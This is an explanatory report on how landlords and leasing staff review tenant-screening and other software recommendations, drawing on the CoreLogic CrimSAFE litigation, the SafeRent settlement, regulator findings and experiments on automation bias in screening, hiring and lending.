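# Human oversight of AI recommendations in rental housing

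## How do AI recommendations enter a landlord's decisions?

Human oversight of AI recommendations in rental housing means having a person check what software proposes before it affects a tenant. Landlords and property managers buy software that proposes whom to accept, what rent to charge, whose lease to renew and when to start an eviction. A recommendation is any output that proposes a decision for someone to accept or reject, such as a score with a verdict, a suggested rent or a drafted notice. A human is in the loop if the decision takes effect only after a person approves it. RICS, the British professional body for surveyors, calls human judgment essential when a landlord screens tenants with AI. How much that judgment helps depends on what the person can see and whether they can do anything other than agree.

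In rental housing, "AI" can refer to several kinds of software. Some of it applies fixed rules, such as recommending rejection for every applicant with an eviction record. Some calculates a statistical score. TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, sells a ResidentScore that estimates how likely an applicant is to face eviction. The newest tools use language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to answer renters' questions, draft letters and summarize leases. *Rental Housing* (2025), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, defines AI more narrowly, as systems that continually get better at their tasks. That definition excludes fixed rules, but landlords get recommendations based on them through the same products, and a person has just as much reason to check them.

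### The people, and one tenancy

A rental property's owner, who takes the profit or loss, may be one person with a spare apartment or a corporation with thousands. Many owners hire a management company to advertise units, collect rent and enforce leases on their behalf, and GAO uses the word "owners" for both owners and management companies. Leasing agents and property managers work at the building itself. At some properties, leasing office staff are the only employees on site, according to Multi-Housing News' *AI—and Renter Choice—Are Reshaping the Leasing Agent's Job*. Software vendors sell to the owner or the manager, and tenants rarely deal with them knowingly. For *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), the Californian advocacy group TechEquity asked more than 1,000 renters which company had screened them. Only 3% named a screening company, while 76% named their landlord or management company.

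A head office may choose the criteria, a vendor may turn them into software, and a leasing agent who had no part in either may pass the result on to the applicant.

A renter who asks a question through an online listing may get a reply from an AI agent, which is software built on a language model that takes actions as well as giving advice. The company EliseAI (2026) describes one such agent in Zillow's rental listings that answers questions and schedules tours. Software can also sort the early inquiries and recommend which ones the leasing agent should pursue. A renter near the bottom of that list may never hear from a person, even though few people would call the sorting a housing decision.

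When a renter applies, a screening company gathers their credit, criminal and eviction records, checks their income and sends the landlord a tenant-screening report, often with a score or verdict. RICS says most tools give a risk score, a traffic-light rating or a list of concerns. For example, a gap in someone's rental history might be flagged "medium risk". The manager has to work out what the flag means and what to do about it.

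A different product, revenue management software, uses occupancy, market trends and the prices of comparable units to forecast demand and recommend a rent. A manager can accept or change the recommendation, unless an auto-accept setting has already applied it.

As a lease nears its end, the landlord must decide whether to offer a new one and at what price. Software can recommend the new rent, send the offer and follow up with the tenant. It can also recommend not offering a new lease, which the trade calls non-renewal. EliseAI's platform covers renewals, tours, maintenance and late rent, according to RENX's *Less than half of multifamily operators have integrated AI into operations* (2026).

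If the renter falls behind, the landlord begins enforcing the lease with a reminder, a late fee, a formal notice and perhaps an eviction filing. The AI's recommendation may be a drafted notice or a prompt to file. Landlords have a strong motive to automate this work. Commercial Observer's *The AI Lifelines That Property Investors and Managers Are Grabbing* describes a survey of 505 real estate professionals in which 21% named managing delinquent accounts and collections as an operational problem, more than named any other.

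Mistakes do more harm at some steps than at others. A wrong answer about parking wastes an afternoon, while a wrongful eviction filing can appear in the renter's next screening report, where another landlord's software may treat it as a reason to decline her.

### Four arrangements

At any of these steps, the landlord's choice of software and settings determines how much is left for a person to do.

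In the simplest arrangement, the software supplies facts. Zillow's Rental Manager gives the landlord an applicant's credit history, background check, residence history, and verification of income and employment. TechEquity found that it adds no score or recommendation, so the landlord has to read the material and judge the applicant.

Other software makes recommendations to the landlord. RentGrow, the screening service of the property software company Yardi, supplies an applicant's reports with a letter grade at the top. The landlord can read everything below the grade, but a landlord in a hurry may not.

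In a third arrangement, software acts unless someone stops it. Young (2026), in *The tech shifts property managers can’t ignore in 2026*, advises managers to make more use of late-fee automation and automatic rent reminders; she is a researcher at Buildium, which sells software for both. Once a manager turns on automatic late fees, the software charges tenants whose payments miss the deadline. A tenant who has arranged with the office to pay on the tenth will still be charged if nobody has entered the arrangement.

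Finally, some software acts alone. In February 2026 the news site SFGate described a 280-unit apartment complex with no leasing office, where AI handles everything from the tour to lease signing, as well as management tasks after move-in. Slashdot's *AI Now Helps Manage 16% of America's Apartments* quotes the report at length. SFGate's reporter saw only the renter's side of the process, so an employee elsewhere may still approve applications. An EliseAI executive told the reporter that the company has long-term plans for "fully autonomous buildings".

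These arrangements can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a landlord accepts every letter grade without looking further, a tool that only recommends has the same effect on applicants as one that decides alone. TechEquity also asked about 400 California landlords in a survey how they use the scores and recommendations they receive. About 37% said they follow them, and 60% said they review them individually. These answers are self-reported, and landlords may well overstate how careful they are.

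### What a person needs in order to decide

Approving an AI recommendation is a real decision only if the person could have found a reason to reject it and acted on that reason. This requires full information, enough time and skill, and the authority to say no.

Full information means the facts behind the recommendation, its reasons and known error rate, any relevant circumstances the software lacks, and the consequences of acting on it. Landlords often have much less than this. Advocacy groups told GAO that screening algorithms may produce a recommendation without disclosing the data behind it or how the data were weighed, so neither owner nor renter can spot an error. The National Consumer Law Center, a US legal advocacy group, writes in *Digital Denials* that landlords sometimes receive only a score or recommendation. In TechEquity's survey of California landlords, 28% received only a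 recommendation and another 10% only a risk score. Some of the landlords who say they "individually review" a recommendation may therefore have nothing to check it against.

Authority means that the person may override the recommendation and that the employer will accept the result. A leasing agent who must send every exception to a regional office, and knows that the office dislikes exceptions, has little authority.

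Reviewing an AI recommendation takes time and skill, which are perhaps the easiest requirements to neglect. Someone has to read the file and know, for example, that an eviction filing means a landlord went to court, not that the landlord won. Even a capable reviewer is open to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when available evidence shows it is wrong.

A person can approve every decision and still lack one of these. Imagine a manager who signs off on every application at a 200-unit building. The owner lets her overrule the software, and she has half an hour for each file. For one applicant, her screen shows only a low score and the word "decline". The score is low because of an eviction filing against another person with the same name. She has no way to know that, so she confirms the denial. A date of birth next to the court record would have let her catch the error,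 but another half hour would not have helped. Such mix-ups do happen. Renters have sued RentGrow after it matched them with other people's eviction or criminal records, and Urban Institute's *Opening the “Black Box” of Tenant Screening* (2025) examines how hard it is to match such records accurately without unique identifiers.

### Four legal terms

Most of the documented disputes come from the United States, and a few terms of American law recur in them.

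The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination in selling, renting or financing homes because of race, color, religion, sex, national origin, familial status or disability. It applies whether or not software played a part in the decision.

Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face, such as a ban on anyone with a criminal record, disproportionately harms a protected group. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact liability a low priority.

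The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs companies that compile reports on consumers, including tenant-screening companies. It requires them to follow reasonable procedures to assure the greatest possible accuracy, and it also places duties on landlords who use their reports.

Adverse action is a denial or an offer on worse terms, such as a larger deposit. A landlord who takes adverse action because of something in a consumer report must notify the applicant.

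### How many landlords use these tools

Estimates of AI use vary a good deal depending on who runs the survey and whom they ask. The most independent recent figure comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), which uses a nationally representative survey of US workers. In April 2026, 56.5% of those in real estate, rental and leasing said they used generative AI (software that produces text or images) for their job, up from 42.2% a year earlier. The sector includes sales agents and car-rental clerks as well as people who manage apartments. Its figures also fluctuate, falling from 45.6% in July 2024 to 23.5% three months later, probably because the survey had few respondents in this industry. The upward trend is more reliable than any single value.

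Trade surveys come closer to the people in question, but companies with something to sell paid for several of them:

- The Institute of Real Estate Management, a professional association, worked with the software vendor AppFolio. IREM (2025) reports that the share of property managers using AI tools rose from 21% in late 2023 to 45% in mid-2025.
- Young, writing for Buildium in February 2026, gives a rise from 20% to 58%. She describes the interval as one year in one place and 18 months in another.
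- In a 2024 survey for the National Apartment Association's *Property Management Industry Pulse* (2025), 57% of respondents said their companies were adopting AI.
- EliseAI puts the figure at 89%, from a survey of 350 US decision-makers in multifamily housing, the trade's name for apartment buildings. Its survey of 50 Canadian operators, which RENX reported, found fewer than half with AI integrated into their operations.

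About half of US property managers seem to have used AI in 2025, and the share is probably somewhat higher in 2026. IREM found that most users rely on general tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. Young found that managers most often use AI to write property descriptions and messages to customers, and that only 8% of her respondents had fully automated any workflow. These surveys count a manager who only polishes listings with ChatGPT as a user, even though no tenant's application or lease depends on it.

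The number of firms using the software may be a poor guide to how many tenants it reaches, because a few large landlords can account for a great many apartments. The company EliseAI claims to be involved in one of every six apartments in the United States, but this figure doesn't show whether its software only answers the phone at a given building or does much more.

Tenant screening is older than the current wave of AI and much more widespread. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, estimated in its *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* (2022) that a majority of landlords use tenant-screening reports. RentRedi, a vendor of screening and rental software, polled nearly 700 independent landlords in March and April 2025 and found that 88% run a certified screening report, according to Multifamily Executive's *Background Checks Are Top Tier for Tenant Screening*. Not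 every report contains a recommendation, but almost two-thirds of landlords in TechEquity's California sample received an AI-generated score or recommendation, and about a fifth received predictions of how the applicant would behave as a tenant. Some of these landlords would probably say no if a trade survey asked whether they use AI.

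## What does a tenant-screening report show the person who decides?

A tenant-screening report can reach the landlord within seconds. To produce it, a screening company gathers records, matches them to the applicant, drops those the landlord does not want, calculates a score, compares it with a threshold and turns the result into a verdict. Each step loses information, so a leasing agent may see only two words instead of a court file with a date, a charge and an outcome.

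Vendors rarely explain their products in much detail, so lawsuits are among the better sources on how they work. The main example is CrimSAFE, a tool for checking criminal records that CoreLogic sold to landlords. A Connecticut mother and a local fair housing group sued CoreLogic in 2018, and the case went to a ten-day trial. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2023), the US District Court for the District of Connecticut described the product in detail, including the wording of its settings page.

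### Gathering records and matching them to a name

CoreLogic's database held more than half a billion criminal records from over 800 jurisdictions. Screening companies sometimes get records straight from the courts, but more often they buy them from data brokers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found in its 2022 market report that brokers may buy data in bulk and refresh it only periodically. If a court dismisses a case in March but the broker's copy dates from January, a report in April will still list the case as open. A record that a judge has sealed (closed to the public) can keep appearing in reports for the same reason.

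Some of the source records are unreliable before anyone copies them. The CFPB cites a study of 3.6 million eviction court records in which 22% of state eviction cases were ambiguous or false. Reports also usually omit whether the applicant paid her previous landlord, which is the most obviously relevant fact about her. Industry estimates suggest that the consumer reporting system includes rent payments for only about 2% of US renters. A report on a renter with ten years of on-time payments and one disputed eviction case may therefore show only the eviction case.

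The screening company next decides which records belong to the applicant. With CrimSAFE, leasing staff enter a name, a date of birth and a current address, and CoreLogic uses a proprietary matching process to search the database for that person. Without a unique identifier, the company has to choose how closely a record must match.

The CFPB's *Consumer Snapshot* (2022), which draws on complaints and interviews with renters, describes companies that matched records on first and last name alone. Others ran "wildcard" searches, which bring in people whose names share only a few letters with the applicant's. Name-only matching is probably riskier for Hispanic, Asian and Black renters, because last names are less varied in those groups. The bureau said in an advisory opinion that name-only matching falls short of the accuracy the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. Stricter matching would still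 not prevent every mix-up, because twins, for example, share a last name and usually a date of birth. One renter complained that his report included his twin brother's address in Georgia, where he had never lived, and criminal records that he thought were also his brother's.

A person could catch many of these mistakes, but according to the CFPB, a manual check of court data costs around $7, while a screening company rarely pays more than $1 for a credit report or court record. Only five of the 17 companies the bureau examined advertised any manual verification, and some of those may do it only after a dispute or at a landlord's request. In its *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening*, the US research and advocacy group Upturn calls the matching of court records "unavoidably inaccurate" and argues that it should end.

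Whatever method the company uses, the landlord cannot see how doubtful the match was, because a near-certain match and a guess can produce the same message.

### The landlord's filter

CoreLogic sold two versions of its criminal check. The cheaper one, CrimCHECK, gave the landlord every record that matched the applicant. CrimSAFE first removed the records that the landlord had declared irrelevant.

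The landlord did this by filling in a grid. Its rows were 36 types of offense, such as "assault related offenses", and its four columns separated felony convictions, other convictions, felony charges and other charges. In each of the 144 cells, the landlord entered a lookback period, the number of years for which a record of that kind should count against an applicant. The period could be zero to 99 years for a conviction and zero to seven for a charge. If a landlord entered ten years for felony assault convictions, CrimSAFE would flag one from nine years ago and ignore one from 11 years ago. Entering 99 made the exclusion effectively permanent.

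Over the same period and for the same pool of applicants, CrimCHECK reported criminal records for 14% and CrimSAFE, with its filter, for 6%. Filtering can help applicants because a leasing agent who never sees an old, minor conviction can't hold it against them.

But the grid treats the remaining records crudely. Two applicants whose records fall in the same cell and are equally old get the same result, regardless of what each did or how they have lived since. The person who chose the settings did so by category of offense, without knowing anything about the applicants. An individualized assessment, meaning a review of one applicant's circumstances, can only happen afterwards, and it may not happen at all.

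CoreLogic let its customers choose their settings but had some influence on the choice. When new customers asked for advice, its account managers told them what other landlords had chosen and added that the decision was theirs. CoreLogic also warned in a training slide that leaving categories blank would lead to "high declines". In a summary of 2018 for WinnResidential, a national management company with over 120,000 apartments, CoreLogic listed WinnResidential's settings as ones to "possibly increase" if the company was having trouble with crime at its properties. The settings flagged 762 searches that year, or 2.2% of WinnResidential's applicants.

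A manager with full access to a CrimSAFE record couldn't easily check whether the filter had worked properly, because the record showed the offense but not the category CoreLogic had assigned it. If CoreLogic had put a minor offense in a serious category, the manager would have had to notice that the flag didn't fit the landlord's settings. Upturn's *Comments to the CFPB on data brokers* lists misdemeanors reported as felonies among the common mistakes in background checks, along with missing court outcomes and single incidents that appear several times.

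### What the leasing office saw

A CrimSAFE report had a section headed "Lease Decision". The credit result was an acceptance, an acceptance with conditions or a decline. The criminal-history result was an acceptance or the words "Record(s) Found", a default that landlords could change. Some replaced it with "further review", from which the leasing agent could at least see that there was still something to do.

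CoreLogic gave its customers conflicting accounts of what the result meant. In a 2015 sales document, it promised an "accept/decline leasing decision" and said it would relieve staff of interpreting criminal records. In its training, it told the same staff to confirm that a record belonged to the applicant and then consult the landlord's own policy. A leasing agent who believed the sales document would have seen little reason to do either.

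Staff could do this checking only if they could see the record. By default, every new user could see the full version, which included the court or agency, the case number, the filing date, the offense, the outcome and any sentence. A landlord could turn off this access for chosen employees by unticking a box labeled "backup data". WinnResidential and some other landlords did so for their on-site staff. A WinnResidential executive explained that personal interests, such as commissions, might sway leasing staff. That worry is reasonable, and a trained reviewer at head office may well be fairer than an agent with a unit to fill. But this arrangement works only if someone at head office opens the record before the leasing office turns the applicant away.

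That did not happen when Carmen Arroyo applied to have her son, Mikhail, live with her. An accident in July 2015 had left him with a brain injury, unable to walk, talk or look after himself. By April 2016 he was ready to leave his nursing home. Arroyo, who was also his court-appointed conservator, wanted to move with him into a two-bedroom apartment at ArtSpace Windham, the WinnResidential complex in Connecticut where she already lived. She told the on-site property manager that he was disabled.

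On April 26 the manager entered his details into CrimSAFE. The credit result was "Accept with Conditions". The criminal result was "Record(s) Found", followed by an instruction to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant". The manager couldn't do that because her version of the report identified the record only as a "criminal court action" from Pennsylvania. She told Carmen Arroyo that the application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

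The record was a pending charge of retail theft from before the accident. No court had convicted him of it. His mother tried to get the report from CoreLogic, which at first demanded a power of attorney that her son no longer had the legal capacity to grant. CoreLogic later agreed to accept her certificate of conservatorship, but only with a visible court seal, which the copies she sent lacked. She learned the reason for the denial in December 2016, after the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had taken up her case. She then sent his medical history to the Pennsylvania court, and in April 2017 she received confirmation that the charge had been withdrawn. WinnResidential accepted him that June, ten days after a state civil rights hearing and almost 14 months after turning him down.

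In its answer to the state complaint, WinnResidential admitted that it didn't know the facts behind the criminal findings and said that it hired a vendor and placed its "trust" in the results. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit repeated this account in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), when it upheld the rejection of the discrimination claim against CoreLogic. But the US District Court for the District of Connecticut pointed out that WinnResidential's executives could have opened the full record at any time.

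The on-site manager knew about Mikhail Arroyo's condition but could not see the record. Executives had access to it, but no routine required them to look. Anyone with both pieces of information would have seen an unproven shoplifting charge against a man who could no longer walk. The failure is harder to excuse because the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had issued guidance on April 4, 2016, that an arrest without a conviction could not justify excluding someone. CoreLogic emailed the guidance to its customers on April 15, and a WinnResidential vice president confirmed receipt the next day. Ten days later, the company's settings still treated a charge alone as disqualifying.

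### Scores and thresholds

CrimSAFE's criminal result refers to something that a person with access can look up. A score is harder to trace back to any one fact because it combines many into a single number.

The SafeRent Score, from the screening company SafeRent Solutions, runs from 200 to 800. *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of a Massachusetts class action, describes an algorithm that relies heavily on credit history and eviction data. A landlord who receives only the number can't tell whether an unpaid phone bill or a recent eviction lowered it, though most people would treat the two very differently.

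A cut-off turns the score into a verdict. Suppose the cut-off for a building is 500. An applicant with 499 gets "decline" and one with 501 gets "approve", though the two are practically indistinguishable. An applicant with 210 gets the same "decline" as the one with 499. A reviewer needs to see the score and the cut-off, not only the verdict, to pick out the near misses and spend more time on them.

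In the Massachusetts dispute, two Black women alleged that the algorithm's score ignored their housing vouchers, which are public subsidies that pay part of a tenant's rent directly to the landlord. In a hypothetical case where a voucher covers $1,500 of a $2,000 monthly rent, the tenant owes $500 and the public agency pays the rest, whatever her credit history. If the score leaves out the voucher, she gets the same score as someone with an identical credit file who must pay the full $2,000.

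Her past debts may be some guide to whether she would miss her own $500 payment. That is a reason to estimate this smaller risk, but it doesn't justify leaving out the voucher. SafeRent settled the case in 2024, so the allegation never went to trial.

One of the plaintiffs, Mary Louis, had strengths that a score built mainly on credit and eviction data would not reflect. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* reports that she had a recommendation from her landlord of 17 years and a co-signer with a high credit score. The Conference is an advocacy coalition and presents her case as a warning, but any reviewer could read these ordinary documents in a few minutes.

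Some screening products also predict how an applicant will behave as a tenant. TechEquity found a 2019 sample report from the screening company Naborly with separate predictions for late payment, property damage, early departure and eviction. Such predictions may draw on market data, other tenants' records and even social media profiles. A landlord can check a conviction with the courthouse but has no comparable way to check a prediction that an applicant will damage the property.

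Landlords can judge such a forecast only if they know how often similar ones came true, and they seldom have that information. The CFPB found no independent or public evidence that screening reports reliably predict how tenants will behave. Testing a model against later outcomes and documenting the results is normal in consumer lending, but it didn't appear to be common among tenant-screening companies. The bureau also warned that a bare score may magnify the effect of a wrong or outdated record.

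### How often are the records wrong?

Regulators have better evidence about the kinds of errors in tenant-screening reports than about how common they are. The CFPB received about 26,700 complaints related to tenant screening between January 2019 and September 2022. Nearly two-thirds of them (17,240) were about incorrect information. Monthly complaints rose from about 300 to almost 700 over the period.

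The bureau itself said that none of this amounts to an error rate. It identified some of the complaints by searching for words such as "rent" and "evict", so a number of them probably concern ordinary credit reports. But many renters never see their report and can't complain about a mistake they don't know of. There may well be more of these missing complaints than irrelevant ones, but we can't tell from the data.

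The Leadership Conference cites a 2020 investigation by The Markup and The New York Times, which found hundreds of federal lawsuits over screening reports containing someone else's records, the same kind of mix-up that led renters to sue RentGrow. In December 2020 the US government sued AppFolio, which sells property management software with built-in screening, alleging that the company had no reasonable procedure for noticing when names or other identifiers within one report contradicted each other. Such contradictions suggest that a report mixes several people's records, and an attentive reader could spot them without special tools.

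Renters have a legal right to dispute errors, but doing so rarely helps them get the apartment. A screening company may take up to 30 days to respond, and by then the landlord has usually found someone else. A correction at one company doesn't carry over to the others, and the CFPB points out that five landlords on the same block might use five different companies. The person reviewing the application may therefore be the only one who can correct the mistake while the apartment is still available.

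### Finding the wrong flags

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply to a landlord and 100 of them actually have a record that disqualifies them under the landlord's criteria. The software flags 95 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags 3% of the other 900, which is 27 people. The landlord receives 122 flags, and 27 of them, or 22%, are wrong.

The vendor could still advertise the product as 97% accurate, because it gave the right result for 968 of the 1,000 applicants. But more than one flag in five is a mistake, and that figure is more useful to the reviewer, who has to decide about the flagged applicants.

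If her screen shows only "Record(s) Found", she can't tell the 122 cases apart. Rejecting everyone would deny 27 people an apartment for no good reason, and accepting everyone would make the screening pointless. With the right details, she could find most of the 27. The table divides the 27 among four common types of error, again with invented numbers.

| What went wrong | Wrong flags | What the reviewer needs to see |
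|---|---|---|
| The record belongs to someone else | 12 | Full name, date of birth and address in the court record, next to those on the application |
| A minor offense appears as a serious one | 6 | The offense and sentence as the court recorded them, and the category the software used |
| The report omits a dismissal or withdrawal | 5 | The current outcome of the case, from the court |
| The record is sealed, or too old to count | 4 | The filing date, the landlord's lookback period and a fresh search at the court |

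The problems in the first two rows can be fixed with a fuller report and someone who reads it. Missing outcomes and sealed records are harder to detect because the report may look fine. The reviewer has to check with the court, and she needs the case number to do so. If the court can no longer find a case under that number, sealing is one possible explanation.

Even a careful check will miss some errors. A reviewer might still confuse twins if the court record gives only an initial. She will also miss the five applicants with disqualifying records whom the software failed to flag, unless she looks at some unflagged files.

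The share of wrong flags also depends on how many applicants have a disqualifying record. If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants had one, the same software would flag 19 of them correctly and about 29 of the other 980 by mistake, so roughly 60% of the flags would be wrong. This case may be closer to what large landlords see, given that CrimSAFE flagged only 2.2% of WinnResidential's applicants in 2018. CrimSAFE's real error rates could be much lower than the invented ones, but with any fixed rate of false matches, a flag is more likely to be wrong when disqualifying records are rarer.

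Checking the flags need not cost much. The CFPB estimates that a manual check of court data costs about $7, so verifying all 122 flags in the first example would cost about $854, or 85 cents for each of the 1,000 applicants, not counting the reviewer's time. Applicants typically pay $40 to $59 to apply.

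## Do landlords and their staff correct bad recommendations?

Landlords and their staff sometimes depart from recommendations, but seeing a score makes them more likely to reject applicants, and fuller details help applicants less than one might hope. The direct evidence consists of one experiment, some surveys and a few interview studies, none of which measures how often people override real recommendations in a working leasing office.

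### An experiment with invented applicants

*Which Information Matters* (Wonyoung So, 2022) tested how the layout of a screening report affects landlords' decisions. The study recruited 209 people who said they were landlords through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each judged 25 invented applicants, of whom five had no record, ten had an eviction record and ten had a criminal record. All had a "fair" credit score, and the reports left out names so that landlords could not guess applicants' race from them. For each applicant, the landlord could accept, accept with a security deposit of up to three months' rent, or reject.

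Each landlord saw one of three versions of the report. Sixty-five learned only that a record existed, much like the property manager who turned down Mikhail Arroyo. Another 73 saw a risk score of low, medium or high and had to click a link to read the details. The remaining 71 saw all the details but no score.

Under So's scoring rule, applicants without a record were scored "low". Applicants with an arrest, a misdemeanor, or an eviction case that was filed, dismissed or settled were scored "medium". Those with an eviction order, a felony conviction or an entry on the sex-offender registry were scored "high".

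The table shows what share of applicants the landlords accepted, with or without a deposit. The percentages are calculated from the odds that So reports before adjusting for the landlords' characteristics.

| Applicant's record | Landlord saw only that a record existed | Landlord saw a score, with details behind a link | Landlord saw full details and no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction case filed, dismissed or settled | 74% | 65% | 74% |
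| Eviction ordered by a court | 73% | 42% | 68% |
| Arrest, charge or misdemeanor conviction | 72% | 57% | 67% |
| Felony conviction or sex-offender registration | 75% | 38% | 55% |

Applicants without a record did well under every version, with acceptance rates between 92% and 95%.

Reading the full details of an eviction record did not make landlords more likely to accept applicants whose case had ended in a dismissal or settlement. They accepted 74% of these applicants either way. Landlords who could read the details accepted almost as many applicants with an eviction order (68%), and the difference could be due to chance. Yet many eviction filings never lead to an eviction. In Washington, DC, only 5.5% of those filed in 2018 did, according to figures So cites.

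Scores had a larger effect. Compared with a bare notice that a record existed, a "high" score cut acceptance by about 30 percentage points or more. A "medium" score cut it from 72% to 57% for criminal records. The drop for eviction records, from 74% to 65%, could be due to chance. Scores also raised the deposit for conditional acceptances, by about 0.35 months' rent for a medium score and 0.4 months' for a high score, or roughly $700 and $800 on an apartment that rents for $2,000 a month.

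So interprets these results as automation bias, since the landlords could have opened the details and judged for themselves. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it. The scores broadly agreed with the records, so a landlord who became warier of a "high" applicant wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Some may have found the score a useful summary of legal terms they didn't understand. Only the landlords who saw scores clearly distinguished an eviction order from a filing, although they did so by rejecting more people with orders, not by accepting more with filings.

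The better evidence for automation bias is at the medium level, where a dropped charge or an old misdemeanor came with a warning and participants could see the facts with one click. The experiment doesn't show how many landlords would catch a plainly wrong score, such as "high" for a dismissed case or for a stranger's conviction, because no participant saw one.

The landlords also explained their decisions in writing. Of those whose answers So classified, 54 (nearly half) applied a blanket rule to eviction records. Most didn't mention that cases can end in different ways, and one who did know this still rejected everyone with an eviction case. Landlords gave criminal records more attention. Sixty-six, or 60%, said they considered details such as the type of charge, its date and whether it led to a conviction. A fuller report may therefore help more with criminal records than with evictions,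 where the reader must first understand what a filing is.

The participants were probably not typical professional managers. The researcher, So, couldn't verify that they were landlords, and 87% said they managed ten units or fewer. They had no real apartment to fill and no money to lose. But they had to spend at least a minute on each report, which may be longer than a busy office spends on some applicants.

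### What landlords and housing advocates report

Surveys cover many more real decisions, but in less detail. In TechEquity's survey of California landlords, 37% said they follow the recommendations they receive. Landlords with one to four units made up 57% of the sample but 62% of those who said this, so about 40% of small landlords follow the recommendations, compared with about a third of larger ones. With some 400 people surveyed, that gap may well be due to chance. The survey is also a little less independent of the experiment than it looks, because So helped to design it.

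The National Consumer Law Center surveyed 253 lawyers and housing counselors who help renters. TechEquity reports that 54% of them said private landlords rarely consider extenuating circumstances, and 24% said landlords never do. The Center adds in *New report examines how abuse and bias in tenant screening harm renters* that landlords are unlikely to hear disputes. But lawyers and counselors mostly meet renters after something has gone wrong, and an applicant whose landlord spots the error and approves the application has no reason to call a lawyer. The survey answers therefore probably make landlords look worse than they are. Landlords' own answers are likely to be biased in their favor.

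The American Sociological Association's *Study Explores the Role of Landlords in Housing Discrimination* describes research published in 2021, in which sociologists studied 157 landlords at work in the cheaper rental markets of Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington, DC. The larger and more professional landlords tended to use algorithms that check income, credit, criminal history and residential history. Small owners relied more on informal, subjective judgment. According to So, who draws on the same research, only about half of those with one to five units ran formal checks: 44% looked at credit, 56% at criminal records and 59% at evictions. Small owners were also more willing to negotiate.

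So expects large landlords to show even more automation bias than the people in his experiment, because they need standard rules to handle so many applications. He may be right, but only about ten of his 209 participants managed more than 50 units, and TechEquity's figures point slightly the other way. Following a recommendation may also involve different things for large and small landlords. A large company often sets the criteria itself, as CoreLogic's customers did, so a manager who follows the result is applying her employer's policy. An owner with two apartments who accepts a standard score is using the screening company's criteria.

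Research at the University of York suggests that in England some of the judgment about tenants is moving to an earlier stage. *Algorithmic Tenancies and the Ordinal Tenant* (Wallace, Beer, Burrows and two colleagues, 2025) examines digital risk-profiling of private renters. The project included 122 in-depth interviews, 50 of them about private renting, according to the Housing Studies Association's summary, *The rise of algorithmic tenant referencing in England's private rented sector*. The team describes the rise of "tenant passports", for which tenants arrange their own references instead of leaving this to landlords or letting agents. How well tenants manage their digital profiles then matters more, and the researchers conclude that such systems favor the ideal professional tenant over people on the margins. A letting agent who receives a finished profile may also have less reason to ask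 about an irregular income or a gap in the tenant's history. Interviews can reveal such a shift, but they can't measure how often agents seek information beyond the profile.

### Professional reviewers in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a much larger experiment on hiring and lending to test whether human reviewers prevent an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

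The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, to stand in for job performance. The participants also played a game in which they received money from a lender, saw it triple and decided how much to return. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well at each task. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and they favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

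Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Those with advice saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

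The warning had little apparent effect, since the professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. They didn't follow either closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and report finding no automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following the AI every time.

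The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favored women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favored men. The generic AI also led them to disfavor Italians. People can ignore most of a biased system's advice and still reproduce its bias if the advice changes some of their close decisions in the same direction.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab has summarized the same experiment in two ways. A 2024 article reports that the reviewers "largely ignored AI advice". A later one, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasizes that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one, and warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. Both summaries are accurate, but readers could draw quite different conclusions about what is wrong with human review depending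 on which one they saw.

Other research is similarly divided. Gaudeul and colleagues describe some studies in which people ignore algorithms and others in which people follow them blindly. Several studies they cite suggest a third pattern, selective reliance, in which people accept advice that supports what they already believe. For example, a leasing manager might accept a "decline" recommendation at once if she is suspicious of the applicant, but check the full record first if she likes them. Her overrides would then correct real mistakes, but mainly for applicants she likes.

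### What carries over to a leasing office

The European professionals could see each applicant's age, education, income and interview result next to the AI's grades, so they could form their own opinion. A leasing agent who sees only "Record(s) Found" doesn't have this information and will probably defer to the recommendation more. The same difference may explain why the two experiments seem to disagree, because So's report showed the score first and put the details behind a link. This explanation is only a guess, since the participants also differed in experience and in what they stood to gain.

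The warning would probably fail in tenant screening too. The professionals knew that the generic AI could discriminate and still didn't treat its advice differently. An instruction in a screening report to verify the result, like the one on the Connecticut manager's screen, is unlikely to work better, particularly if staff can't see the record.

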